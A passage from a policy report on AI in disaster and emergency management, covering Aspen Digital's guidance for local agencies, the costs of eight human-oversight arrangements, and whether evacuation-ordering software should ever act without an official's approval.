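M-25-21 does not bind states, counties or cities. Local officials issue most evacuation orders and run most dispatch centres, so the federal rules cover the hurricane forecast and some damage maps but few of the decisions about who must leave home or who gets the next ambulance. A county could require the same tests in its contracts, but many counties are too small to negotiate with a software company and would do better to buy together.

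### What emergency managers told Aspen Digital

Voluntary guidance fills some of this gap for local agencies in the United States. Aspen Digital based its guidance on workshops and interviews, held between December 2025 and March 2026, with 49 people from 37 government, nonprofit, intergovernmental and academic organisations. The work is part of AI for Disasters + Emergencies (AIDE), the initiative behind RAND's survey. Because the participants were not a random sample, the study shows what practitioners worry about more reliably than how common each worry is.

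Under Aspen Digital's six principles, AI should be human-centred, human-in-the-loop, transparent, scalable, adaptable and careful with resources. Human-in-the-loop means that AI supports human judgement and public officials stay accountable for decisions based on its output. Aspen Digital also recommends that a person validate the output before anyone acts on it. This recommendation is stricter than Article 14. An agency that followed it literally could not let AI act automatically, even if a person had the chance to veto the action first.

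One jurisdiction applies the principle by having an experienced planner check a language model's review of its emergency plans. Many offices lack the staff to do this. Aspen Digital, citing Argonne National Laboratory, reports that more than half of local emergency management agencies have at most one full-time employee, and nearly a quarter have no dedicated staff. In a one-person office, the employee who asked the model for a plan is also the only one who can check it.

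Participants worried about losing oversight and about weaker human judgement. Some feared that staff, especially the less experienced, would miss errors in a language model's output and base recommendations on them. Others thought AI could erode the experience and empathy the job needs. Agencies are already losing knowledge for reasons other than AI. One emergency manager said his jurisdiction was ready for one incident only because someone had built the necessary capabilities years earlier. The people who understood them belonged to "two or three cycles of preparedness ago", and staff no longer trained on them as they used to.

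If software takes over the routine work through which new staff learn to recognise a bad plan, fewer people will be able to review its work later. But some participants feared that if they avoided AI, they would be unable to understand or challenge actions that other organisations based on it.

The study also lists 14 criteria for choosing a product, in order of how often participants mentioned them. Performance comes first, including whether the product has worked in the real world or only in simulations. It would be hard to show that most of the dispatch planners and language-model planners tested so far have worked in the real world. Cost and user support come next. The risk of error or misuse is eleventh, and reliability, including whether the office could keep working if the technology failed, is twelfth. How often people mention a criterion doesn't show how much it matters, but an office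 that worked down the list might choose a product before it considered error, misuse or reliability.

None of the 14 criteria covers how many of the product's errors the agency's own staff would catch. Aspen Digital's *AI for Disasters + Emergencies* (2026) describes a planned guide to adoption in seven stages, one of which is to try the tool in a controlled setting tied to real work before extending its use. During that trial, the agency could run a drill with planted errors to measure how many its staff catch. The same publication lists when human review is essential as a possible subject for future research.

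### Eight arrangements and what they cost

The rules and guidance combine several ways of keeping people in control. Each addresses a different failure, and an agency with a small budget has to choose which to pay for first.

| Arrangement | Failure it addresses | Cost in time or staff |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | A visible error would otherwise take effect | Minutes for each action, and a reviewer who is always available |
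| Veto | A good order waits because nobody is free to approve it | Little delay, but someone must keep watching |
| Thresholds agreed in advance | Officials hesitate or disagree during the emergency | Planning before the season, and some needless actions |
| Named authority | Nobody knows who decides | Little money, but agencies must agree, and deputies must be on call |
| Trained reviewers | Staff accept bad advice or reject good advice | Regular drills, and about five people for each post staffed day and night |
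| Manual fallback | The software, connection or data fail | Practice on quiet days, and slower work when in use |
| Logs | Nobody can reconstruct the decision afterwards | Little if automatic, plus staff time to read them |
| Independent tests | The product works less well than its seller claims | Money, and weeks or months before use |

Thresholds let officials make the hard part of a decision before an emergency. If a county agrees in May that zones 4 and 5 must leave when a fire crosses the reservoir road, the commander in August only has to confirm that the fire has crossed it. Los Angeles County's new rule on warnings for adjacent zones is such a threshold. Aspen Digital's participants also said that finding triggers for action in existing plans was a promising use of AI. But a threshold covers only what the planners foresaw. One based on the main fire front would not have been triggered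 by the embers that crossed Lake Avenue hours before the front did.

Naming an authority costs the least money but can still take years. Nineteen months after the fires, Los Angeles County's departments had not adopted their joint evacuation plan. The plan should also list deputies in order, so that software or staff can call the next person if the first does not answer.

Trained reviewers are expensive because emergencies can happen at night, so someone must be on duty at all hours. An employee on a 40-hour week who spends an eighth of it on leave, illness and training is available for 35 hours, so covering all 168 hours of the week takes nearly five people. Few local offices could afford that. Several counties could share a reviewer, but that person would know less about each county's roads.

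Logs can show whether officers consider an AI's recommendations before accepting them, though they prevent nothing during the emergency. If a log records when each recommendation appeared and when someone accepted it, a supervisor can see if an officer accepted 30 of them within five seconds each. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically and agencies to keep those logs for at least six months. An emergency service should keep its logs for several years, because six months is too short for a disaster. Official reviews of the Eaton Fire were still under way more than a year and a half after the fire began.

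Even small agencies can have tools tested independently if someone organises joint tests. In 2024 the European Emergency Number Association (EENA) ran pilots of AI tools for emergency call centres, covering translation, transcription, prioritising calls and removing background noise.

The cheaper arrangements also make the expensive ones work better. Approval causes delays if nobody knows who can give it, and a reviewer who rejects the software's plan needs another way to send an ambulance. A small office should therefore start with a named authority, a few thresholds and a paper fallback that staff practise. These require no new posts and would help even if the office never bought an AI tool.

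### Whether software should ever act alone

The case for automatic action is strongest when delay kills people. Suppose the town with one exit road needs an evacuation order at 2 a.m., and the official takes 15 minutes to wake up, read the recommendation and approve it. That delay leaves 225 more vehicles in the town if the fire arrives before everyone has left.

Against this, approval stops some wrong orders. Waiting for it does less harm on average if:

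(1 − p) × c × W > p × D

Here p is the chance that the recommendation is right, c is the share of wrong ones that the reviewer catches, W is the harm from a wrong order and D is the harm that the delay adds to a right one. Suppose p is 90 percent. If the reviewer catches 80 percent of errors, approval is worth the wait when a wrong order does more than about 11 times as much harm as the delay. If an overloaded reviewer catches only a third, the wrong order has to do 27 times as much harm. (The formula leaves out good orders that the reviewer wrongly rejects, which would strengthen the case for automation.)

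The argument for skipping review therefore gets stronger as the review gets weaker. This gives agencies a bad incentive, because an agency that never pays for enough reviewers can later cite their poor record as a reason to automate.

The result also depends heavily on p. If recommendations are right 60 percent of the time and the reviewer catches 80 percent of the errors, waiting for approval is worthwhile when a wrong order does about twice as much harm as the delay. Nobody has published an independent measurement of p for software that recommends evacuation orders, so the formula cannot yet justify letting such software act without approval.

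The argument from accountability is that more is at stake than the number of lives saved. The law gives the power to order an evacuation to officials whom residents can question, sue and, in the case of a Californian sheriff, vote out of office. If an automatic order sent residents into the fire, the sheriff could blame the company's model while the company blamed the county's settings.

A defender of automation can argue that officials still decide, only earlier, when they choose the threshold and switch the system on. This argument is convincing for a simple public trigger, such as a sensor that detects an earthquake or a gauge that shows a river above a set level, because residents can know the rule in advance and an inquiry can check whether it was met. The argument is much less convincing for a learned model whose recommendations depend on thousands of inputs and change with every update,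 because an official who switches it on can't predict what orders it will give.

For wildfires, a reasonable compromise is to let software send some warnings automatically but leave evacuation orders to an official, because a mistaken warning does less harm than a mistaken order. If the official does not respond to a recommended order within three minutes, the system can call a deputy, so that a person still makes the decision when the first official is asleep or on the radio.

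In the Eaton Fire, automatic action could have shortened the time it took to relay the order, but not the much longer wait for information about the fire.
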